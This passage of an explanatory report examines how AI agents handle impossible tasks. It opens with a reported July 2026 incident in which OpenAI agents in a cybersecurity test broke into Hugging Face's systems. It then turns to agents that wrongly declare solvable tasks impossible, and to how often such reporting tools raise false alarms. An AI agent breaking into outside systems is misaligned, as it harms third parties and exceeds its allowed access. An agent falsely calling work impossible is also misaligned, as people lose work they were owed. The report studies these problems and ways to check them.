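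The most serious case happened in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test rather than an experiment on cheating. OpenAI's agents were taking the test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes, and notes that the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's technical report goes further, referring to "the presence of impossible tasks" in the test. Its evidence is that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, which does not prove that all 198 were impossible.

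The incident shows that an agent that keeps trying when it should give up can harm people who have nothing to do with its task. The agents in that test had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, so those products may behave differently.

### Agents that give up too easily

If designers reward agents for saying that a task is impossible, the agents may start to say so when a task is merely difficult. Even a low rate of such errors matters when impossible tasks are rare. Suppose 20 of the same 1,000 tasks are impossible and the agent recognises 84% of them, as Gemini 3 did in the tests by Peng and colleagues. Gemini 3 solved 97.4% of the solvable problems, so it can't have called more than 2.6% of them impossible. At that upper limit, the agent would make about 17 correct claims of impossibility and 25 wrong ones.

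So far, giving agents a way to stop and report does not seem to have made them much less willing to work. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to flag a task reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. Matter included a control project that could be set up properly, and agents did so in every run that Matter graded, never reporting it as impossible. In Gomez's experiment, agents solved 50.6% of the problems without safeguards and 52.5% with both the tool and the policy, although the margin of error includes a possible drop of about 5 percentage points.

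There is less evidence about false alarms. Neither experiment could show how often agents report a problem when nothing is wrong, because Gomez offered the reporting tool only on problems with faulty tests, and Zhu and colleagues included no tasks in which the tools worked. Older models made only one false claim of impossibility in 1,440 runs, but this is weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because those models almost never claimed that a task was impossible.

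An operator can limit the damage from false claims of impossibility by checking them before abandoning the task. If the task has a formal model, a conventional planner can look for a plan or a proof that none exists. If it doesn't, the agent's report should name the obstacle. For example, if an agent reports that a package is on a private server, a person can check that in a minute and may be able to grant access.
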